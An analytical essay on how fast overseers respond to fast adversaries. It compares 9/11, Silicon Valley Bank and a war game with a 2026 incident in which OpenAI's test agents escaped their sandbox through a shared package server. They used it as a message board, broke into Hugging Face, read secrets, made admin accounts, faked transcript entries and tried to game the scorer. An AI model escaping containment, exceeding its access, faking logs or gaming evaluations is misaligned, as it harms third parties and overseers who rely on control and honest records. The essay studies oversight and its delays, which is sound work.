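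### Air defence on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four airliners over the United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field. The 9/11 Commission reconstructed the response from tapes, logs and radar data.

The country's air defence depended on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controlled civilian flights, and NORAD, a joint US-Canadian military command that controlled the fighters. Under the official procedure, a controller who suspected a hijacking would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the news up to FAA headquarters. A coordinator there could ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort plane. The command centre then needed approval from the defence secretary's office before the order could go down NORAD's chain of command to the pilots.

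This procedure relied on three assumptions that were wrong that morning: that the hijacked plane would be easy to identify, that there would be time to consult everyone, and that the hijackers did not intend to crash.

| Flight | FAA staff suspected a hijacking | Air defence sector heard | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03 | none |
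| American 77 | 9:21 | 9:34, only that it was missing | 9:37 | none of a hijacking |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 | none |

The military got its longest warning because controllers in Boston ignored the procedure and telephoned the air defence sector directly, while FAA headquarters never asked the Pentagon for an escort. The general in charge of the region told the sector to launch fighters and "get authorities later". The fighters still took off at 8:53, about six minutes after American 11 had hit the North Tower, and nobody could give them a target.

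Overload was part of the problem with United 175. Its controller was also responsible for American 11, and was searching for that plane when United 175's identification signal changed at 8:47. The controller didn't notice the change for four minutes. When a manager tried to warn the regional managers about a second hijacking, they were busy discussing the first and refused to be disturbed.

American 77 disappeared from radar screens at 8:56. Its controller, who knew nothing about the other hijackings, thought it had crashed. Meanwhile the air defense sector received a false report that American 11, which had already crashed, was still flying and heading for Washington. Within minutes the sector launched fighters from Virginia to intercept it, but a confused flight plan sent them out over the ocean. When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the fighters were about 150 miles away.

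The Rutgers Law Review's *Special Section* on the commission's records attributes the FAA's silence about United 175 to preoccupation with American 11, and its silence about American 77 to the loss of radar and radio contact. Neither explanation applies to United 93. FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking by 9:34. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base themselves, but were told that the decision belonged to people well above them. At 9:49 the FAA's command centre raised the question with headquarters again and learned that "everybody just left the room", and nobody at headquarters ever made the request.

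The 9/11 Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had not crashed. The authorities therefore had at least 41 minutes after the hijacker's message at 9:32, but they took 35 minutes to tell the air defence sector. NORAD officials maintained that they would still have shot the plane down. The commission doubted it, because the pilots over Washington didn't know what threat they faced, where the plane was or whether they could fire.

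The order to shoot took even longer to travel than the warning. Sometime between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to engage. The sector's staff first saw the authorisation in a chat message at 10:31 and did not pass it on because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. It never reached the pilots, whose orders were only to identify aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney incorrectly told the defence secretary that the pilots had the order and had already shot down a couple of planes.

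By 10:45 a second group of fighters was circling Washington under different rules, which let their lead pilot decide whether to shoot. The Secret Service had arranged for these fighters outside the military chain of command. The president and vice president told the commission they hadn't known about them, and the commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters had known either.

Armed aircraft over the same city were following contradictory orders, which is the kind of incoherence premise 2 describes. But pressure didn't cause all of it, because the two agencies were divided before the attack. The FAA's control centres routinely worked with incomplete information, and the agencies had not dealt with a hijacking together since 1993. The Pentagon opened an emergency conference call at 9:29, but the FAA did not join until 10:17, and its representative had no responsibility for hijackings.

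Some decisions that morning were very fast. At 9:25 the FAA's command centre stopped all take-offs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea. After learning at 9:42 that a plane had hit the Pentagon, the centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land. Nobody had given such an order before, and controllers landed about 4,500 planes without an accident.

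On United 93, passengers learned about the other attacks by telephone, voted on whether to fight back, and rushed the cockpit at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijackers attacked. They were unarmed, but they could see what was happening and didn't need anyone's permission.

Speed therefore explains some of the losses better than others. American 11 left too little time even after Boston's shortcut, because the fighters needed about 15 minutes to get into the air. For United 93, the authorities had fighters in the air and more than half an hour to warn them. The delay came from uncertainty about who should decide, and headquarters might just have hesitated longer if the plane had been slower.

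### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023, the bank's parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them and a plan to raise $2.25 billion from investors. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money before finding out whether the bank was sound.

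The next day Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion in eight hours, a quarter of all deposits. That figure comes from the California regulator's review, attached to its commissioner's *Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett* (2023). On average, customers requested $19 billion every three hours and 40 minutes, an amount that Washington Mutual's customers took 16 days to withdraw in 2008. Regulators in 2008 treated a loss of 2% of deposits in a day as a severe case.

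The bank's supervisors, by contrast, worked over months. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank together with the state of California, describes their work in its review of the failure (2023). In November 2021, examiners sent the bank six findings about how it managed its cash and borrowing. In August 2022, they downgraded its ratings and told it that they were preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, to make it fix its problems. They worked on the memorandum for more than seven months, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They also hadn't finished a planned downgrade of its rating for interest-rate risk.

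The supervisors had more time than a comparison of seven months with eight hours suggests, because their window to act began with the first detectable sign of trouble. They had already written down some of the signs, and at least 16 months passed between their November 2021 letter and the run. The review calls their approach "too deliberative" and describes staff who kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. The regional supervisors had formal authority to change ratings themselves, but they usually sought agreement from the Federal Reserve's staff in Washington first.

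Some of this slowness was deliberate. Policymakers had wanted to reduce the burden on banks, and staff felt pressure to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. With the same staff and evidence, supervisors could have decided sooner if their leaders had wanted them to.

Silicon Valley Bank's managers had only hours. They asked a Federal Home Loan Bank, a lender owned by its member banks, for an unusually large loan, but it was midday in California and too late to process the request that day, people familiar with the matter told Fox Business (*How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*). The managers then tried to move $20 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve so that they could borrow there. The transfer needed several procedural steps, and the bank failed before anyone could coordinate them, officials told the Government Accountability Office (*Federal Home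 Loan Banks*, 2024). The bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022.

It is unclear whether faster paperwork could have saved the bank. *Lender of Last Resort* (2025) argues that the bank was still solvent, and that operational limits and regulators' decisions kept it from borrowing enough. The California regulator called it insolvent, citing a cash balance of minus $958 million at the end of the day. The negative balance shows that the bank couldn't pay what it owed that evening, but not that its debts exceeded its assets, so the two accounts are partly about different things.

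The bank expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and $20 billion of collateral would have covered at most a fifth of that. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that better arrangements for emergency borrowing probably wouldn't have prevented the failure, but could have made it more orderly. This seems the safer judgement, although the Federal Reserve was also reviewing its own conduct.

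Once the run began, the authorities acted quickly. They worked through the night, and California's regulator closed the bank at 8:39 a.m. on 10 March, with about $6 billion of withdrawals still queued. On Sunday 12 March, federal authorities announced that every depositor would have access to all their money the next morning, and the Federal Reserve created a new lending programme for other banks. The Fed's ordinary emergency lending, outside that programme, rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion on 15 March, according to the Richmond Fed.

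The case therefore counts against premise 3. The authorities acted too late to save the bank, but they could still use their superior resources, partly because closing it stopped the withdrawals while they decided what to do next.

The evidence about causes is limited. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) states that its staff wrote the review with hindsight in less than seven weeks, and that it doesn't examine events after 8 March. According to the review, it is hard to tell from a single event how much each cause contributed. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, reported that the Federal Reserve had hired outsiders to look at the failure again.

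### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002 the US military held a $250 million war game called Millennium Challenge. It combined live forces with computer simulations and involved over 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. It was meant to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept in which superior information would let American forces act faster than an enemy. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf.

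Early in the game, Van Riper launched a pre-emptive strike on an American fleet of 16 ships, according to OODA Loop. His forces attacked from commercial vessels and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

If real commanders had ten minutes from the first sign of an attack, they could hardly have consulted anyone outside the fleet. Only defences that were already in place, or that local crews could use on their own authority, would have helped. This follows from the time limit alone, and the exercise is very weak evidence of whether a real fleet would have lost, or why.

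The organisers restarted the game and restricted what the opposing force could do. Van Riper's side had to switch on its anti-aircraft radar so that the Americans could destroy it, and was not allowed to fire at approaching troop aircraft. The general in charge had promised "free play" before the exercise, meaning that the opposing force could win. Van Riper later complained that the exercise had become scripted, as Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) recounts.

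He also wrote a report for his superiors, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), which objected to how the organisers had planned to judge the results. One planning document set objectives using words such as "demonstrate" and "support", which he thought were about running the exercise rather than evaluating the concepts. The military kept his report secret for more than 20 years. The journalist who obtained it wrote in The Spokesman-Review that it contradicts parts of the official 752-page account.

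Van Riper had reason to be suspicious. In an exercise the year before, the controllers told him that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although the American commander had never known where they were. War on the Rocks reports that the controllers assumed future sensors would find them.

His complaints discredit the official American victory, but his own victory isn't evidence either, because both results depended on the same kind of assumptions about how well simulated missiles would hit and how well simulated ships would defend themselves. The best-known account of his victory is also his own. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (October 2002) noted that the details had leaked and that the military hadn't officially released them.

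Even if the simulation was accurate, the American side might have lost to the surprise attack either because it decided too slowly or because it had too few defensive weapons to stop so many attackers at once. In the second case, deciding faster wouldn't have helped. The organisers could have tested which explanation was right by repeating the same attack with different response times, but they spent the rest of the exercise on a restricted version of the game.

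### Comparing the cases

| Case | Window | Where the response was slow | Lag or collapse | Was speed the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | About a night at Sedan | Reporting at Houx (7 hours or more), deciding at Sedan (9 hours) | Lag, then collapse within days | Partly, because bad deployment made the window short |
| 11 September 2001 | From 21 minutes (American 11) to at least 41 (United 93) | Passing on warnings and orders | Both | Mostly for the first plane, much less for the last |
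| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | At least 16 months for supervisors, hours for managers | Supervisors' decisions, then emergency borrowing | Lag, with recovery in days | For the managers, in part; for the supervisors, no |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Ten minutes, in a simulation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the three real cases, the slowest steps mostly involved people waiting for information or for someone else's agreement. The attackers didn't have to be extraordinarily fast. The hijacked planes flew at the speed of ordinary airliners, and the German army gained much of its advantage during a single night.

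The three cases give mixed support to the argument about AI. All support premise 1 to some extent, because decisive harm happened before the authorities' response took effect. In France and on 11 September, organisations also became incoherent, as premise 2 predicts. But only France supports premise 3, because Germany captured or destroyed the means France might have used to recover. In the other two cases, American officials cleared the skies within hours of the first hijacking, and financial authorities protected the depositors within four days of the bank's announcement.

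Sliney could order planes to land and the California regulator could close a bank, and these were among the fastest and most effective decisions in either crisis. The French had no such power over the German army. A developer whose AI runs on the developer's own machines is in a similar position to Sliney and the regulator, because it can switch those machines off. If the AI has copied itself onto computers that the developer doesn't control, the developer's position is more like France's.

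The comparison could also be too reassuring. Everyone in these cases thought at human speed, so an AI might leave its overseers much less time to respond. The hijackers on 11 September quickly lost the advantage of surprise, because the passengers of the fourth plane learned what had happened to the others and stopped cooperating. An AI that needed several attempts would face the same problem, but one that acted everywhere at once would give nobody time to learn from its first attack.

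The largest weakness is the choice of cases. People remember these cases because they were failures, and investigators then looked for delays and found them. Slow reporting can be present in every failure even if most institutions with slow reporting cope. Suppose that 100 institutions face a sudden crisis and 10 of them fail, all with slow reporting. If reports also travelled slowly in 60 of the 90 that coped, only 10 of the 70 institutions with slow reporting failed, or one in seven. The four cases show how speed can help to defeat a stronger organisation, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does, because they leave out the institutions that coped, including commands that survived a sudden attack.

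## Where the time went in the OpenAI agent incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the people in the historical cases, the agents were not limited to human speed. Both companies kept logs detailed enough to time most of the important events.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents, but they all fetched software packages from one shared server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained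 to be very persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure its full ability. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk.

### Two warnings and an outage

OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and left their own, so the server became a message board. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

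The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before, but responders did not discover this until July.

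Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it failed. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July (all times here are UTC). They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. One team had seen the board in May, and other responders had in June. So the leaders repaired a faulty server but did not address the agents' behaviour. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

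### The agents' clock

At about 23:00 on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents got one of the company's servers to reveal internal secrets, and at 16:07 they ran their first command there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers).

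Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its timeline, which is quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days, too fast for anyone to have approved each one. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

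The attack as a whole was much slower than its individual actions. More than three days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets. The agents spent some of that time waiting for people. On 10 July several agents asked for access to private datasets. A few received it, but others never heard back.

The agents also had to wait for each other and got in each other's way. One asked the rest to hold off while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, and they did. Another allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead. One agent complained that another group's constant uploads were blocking its work, and on 13 July they began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Boyd's warning about speed without harmony applied to them, although they dealt with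 some of these problems in minutes or hours.

### The afternoon of 19 July

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI's list of events shows what agents did in between:

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself | 2 hours 40 minutes |
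| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:34 | Agents solve an assigned evaluation task | 5 hours 31 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

This is the incident's clearest support for premise 1, because the agents made large gains after their overseers had received an alert. But the gains weren't decisive, because OpenAI still owned the machines. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents were using for messages.

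On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unidentified AI agents. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files of OpenAI's agents and offered them to Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. OpenAI discovered only then that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

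Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server, and OpenAI had weeks of evidence about what its agents were doing with that server. The companies were in contact on 17 July but took three more days to connect the server name to that evidence.

OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but the full shutdown took at least nine more days. It reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down by 23 July, then found another version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July.

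### Adding up the delays

| Interval | Length | What the overseers were slow to do |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 days | Pass on and act on what one team had seen |
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | Recognise that they should stop the agents |
| 5 July, 19:50, to 6 July, 01:16 | 5 hours 26 minutes | Replace the server |
| 8 July, 00:06, to 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours | Notice that agents were online again |
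| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Investigate and begin stopping runs |
| 19 July, 17:37, to 23 July | Up to 4 days | Shut down the research models |

OpenAI appears to have lost most of the time in understanding signals and passing them on. About 54 days passed between 26 May and the first stops on 19 July, and the first two intervals account for 40 of them. The two bursts of action took 11 hours in total, less than 1% of the time. Counting from the first message on 12 May would add two weeks to the delay.

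OpenAI lost most of the 11 and a half days before 19 July because it failed to detect the problem. It already used automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The quick repair on 5 July dealt with a narrower problem than the one OpenAI had. Acting against the models themselves took days, and OpenAI is still developing a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type across the company.

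On 27 June, the responders had most of the important facts and still thought the run could continue, so that day's decision doesn't fit neatly under "understanding" either. Escalating those facts faster would have helped only if someone higher up had judged them differently.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the rule had covered the 27 June alert, which was genuine, the run should have stopped two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. On 19 July, a pause by 12:33 would have come more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

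The best time to act may have been even earlier. According to Willison's timeline, taken from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, 16 days after agents first reached the internet. That model had access to the package server and could learn from the messages earlier agents had left. OpenAI confirms that the agents that rebuilt the board in July had trained while the old one existed, and found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. Wiping the server on 6 July deleted the messages but not what the model had learned. A response in late May could have prevented some of that learning, but by July OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or stop using it.

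In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), Horatau, a security engineer, argues that the agents' abilities explain little about the incident. Horatau calls it a failure of ordinary security, because OpenAI ran hostile code in a sandbox where every agent could reach a shared component with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually break out, so they limit the damage in advance.

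This is a strong objection to premise 4, since OpenAI's slow response would have mattered much less with a better-separated network. But given the network OpenAI had, the agents' speed still mattered. They found a new way out less than two days after the repair, so a company that fixed one hole at a time would have had to keep finding and fixing holes at that pace.

### How Hugging Face responded

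Hugging Face was slower than it would have liked, but much faster than OpenAI. The agents' last recovered action came 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first leak of secrets. This matches the "roughly two and a half days" in Hugging Face's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with much of the response. The language models that the company uses to sort through security data connected the signals that revealed the intrusion. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 logged events, which Hugging Face estimates took hours instead of days. The first attempt at this analysis failed because the commercial models it tried refused requests containing real attack commands. They couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight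 model on its own computers.

Hugging Face concluded that AI let it "match the adversary's speed". That seems true of its analysis but not of its response as a whole, because the agents had gained administrator access within the first day. The worst of the intrusion happened on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. There is no sign that the agents chose the weekend deliberately.

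Hugging Face was also lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. Nobody knows how the company would have fared if it had faced the full group for another day and a half.

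### Would a later system leave as much slack?

OpenAI had more than six weeks between its first warning and the break-in. One could still argue that the incident is a poor guide to the future, because a more capable system would leave its overseers less time.

The incident offers some support for this. The first known attempt to reach the internet through the package server failed on 8 May, and agents succeeded 18 days later. After the July repair, they went from failed attempts to success in about 35 hours. The comparison is rough because the July evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents and a model that had learned from the earlier period, but a future system could have the same advantages.

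The agents took about 101 hours from regaining internet access on 8 July to gaining administrator access across Hugging Face's clusters. A later system that did everything ten times faster would need about 10 hours. Responders as fast as those on 19 July could still begin to stop it in time if an alert came within the first four and a half hours. At 50 times the speed, the attack would take two hours. A response like that of 19 July would then be too slow, but a 30-minute pause rule could still work if the alert came early and the pause took effect quickly. Some steps would probably not speed up that much, because they involve waiting for people and for other companies' systems.

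Detection is a bigger worry than speed. These agents were conspicuous, and they crashed the server they depended on. An AI that tried to stay unnoticed might give its overseers no comparable warning. The UN scientific panel similarly warned in its September brief that agents may learn to plan around safeguards.

OpenAI has responded by improving its monitoring, and says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test after it knew what to look for, and it had tuned the monitors used in its retrospective reviews to the behaviour seen in this incident. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and the alert on 27 June did not lead to a stop. In the long term, OpenAI wants the most severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

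### What the agents were trying to do

The agents weren't trying to outpace their overseers. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into the target program. Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed it worked. But the agents had read a paper about the evaluation and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way.

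OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, but they spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that they had wrongly inferred from the paper. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the answers. The investigators' explanation is probably better, because they could read the agents' reasoning. Either way, the agents acted quickly on a mistaken belief about the scoring and still did damage.

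At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% faked some entries, all in small tests. Whenever the investigators saw agents explain their reasons, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers.

OpenAI therefore fell far behind agents that had no plan to outpace it, but the incident is poor evidence of what would happen if agents resisted. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, one agent assumed a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. The incident doesn't support premise 3, because OpenAI could shut the agents down throughout and did so once it decided to.

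The incident may not be isolated. Wijk and colleagues note reports that other companies' agents improvised similar message boards, but they did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

### How far outsiders could check

People outside OpenAI learned of its role on 21 July, 56 days after agents first reached the internet, so no regulator or outside evaluator relying on public information could have responded sooner. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that rival AI executives pressed for details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the METR and Redwood findings.

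The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and they say an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time available without it. But copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. It also made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. Understanding the incident was therefore slow and uncertain even after the agents had stopped.

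OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators report that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

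The outside inquiry covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out the May warning, the events of 19 July and OpenAI's handling of the incident, and these omissions are the main limitation for a study of response times. Two companies' logs and the inquiry therefore support the timeline of the agents' actions, but the timeline of the overseers' responses rests mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company it brought in to help, validated key findings. OpenAI is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings, and its technical report gives no reason for the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

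## How fast today's AI oversight can act

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell California about the July break-in. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. California and several other places have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. The deadlines in these laws show how soon a government can expect to learn of a problem, but not how soon it can act.

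### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's equivalent is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for doing so.

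| Rules | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Can the recipient order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission can seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
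| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |

Under the EU code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a similar Illinois law with a 72-hour deadline. That law also requires independent audits starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

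The countdown to these deadlines can start long after the first detectable sign of trouble. A developer that hasn't noticed or understood an incident isn't late under California's law, but detecting and understanding took up most of the 54 days between the OpenAI agents first reaching the internet and the first stops. New York's wording is better in this respect, because a developer that already has the relevant facts can't extend its deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

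The three American laws also share the same very narrow definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories require actual harm. One of these three covers catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In all three, the reporting deadline starts running only after harm has occurred, so a report cannot help prevent the first harm.

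The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The incident must occur outside tests designed to produce such deception, and it must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its agents had tried to hide what they did. Investigators have since found that some of the agents faked log entries, so the deception requirement is now easier to meet. The increase in catastrophic risk is still the hardest requirement to meet, because the agents injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

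The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, because a small office that received every alert would soon have a backlog. As a compromise, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports for many kinds of incident and detailed reports for only the most serious. They think a breach like the one at Hugging Face could have a longer deadline, so that responders can concentrate on stopping it.

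An incident report to California or New York only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's own internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to say when the first sign appeared or how long it took to respond. So a regulator could receive every report on time and still be unable to tell whether the industry's response times are improving.

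The two state offices must review each report they receive and may pass it to other parts of government. New York also bans large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a developer with an unsafe model could still meet it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for each later one.

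The European Commission has stronger powers and can fine a developer that refuses to restrict or recall a model. But these powers cover models on the European market, so they may not apply to one that a company is still testing on its own computers in California.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to maintain a kill switch and undergo annual outside audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the OpenAI incident. A kill switch by itself would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but for weeks didn't decide to. Audits might have helped more if an auditor had asked who was responsible for that decision. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen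 SB 53 after the hack*).

### Who can stop a model

The people who can stop a model fastest work for its developer. OpenAI's responders halted the July runs themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later paused some internal work on a model called Astra until stronger security controls were in place, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. So companies do sometimes stop their own work, at least when they have time to consider it.

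It is often unclear who inside a company has the authority to order a model stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publicly name a person who can stop a model, not just recommend stopping it, and to say whether anyone has used or tested that power. Companies that only use AI have the same problem. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a report by the audit firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI to a single role, typically the chief information officer. They add that this person often can't halt a deployment.

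Outsiders have gained more access to AI developers but no power to stop what the developers do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

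Such evaluators could have shortened the slowest steps of the OpenAI incident. Someone inside the company with no stake in finishing the evaluations might have connected what one team saw in May with what another saw in June. But they would then have had to persuade OpenAI to act.

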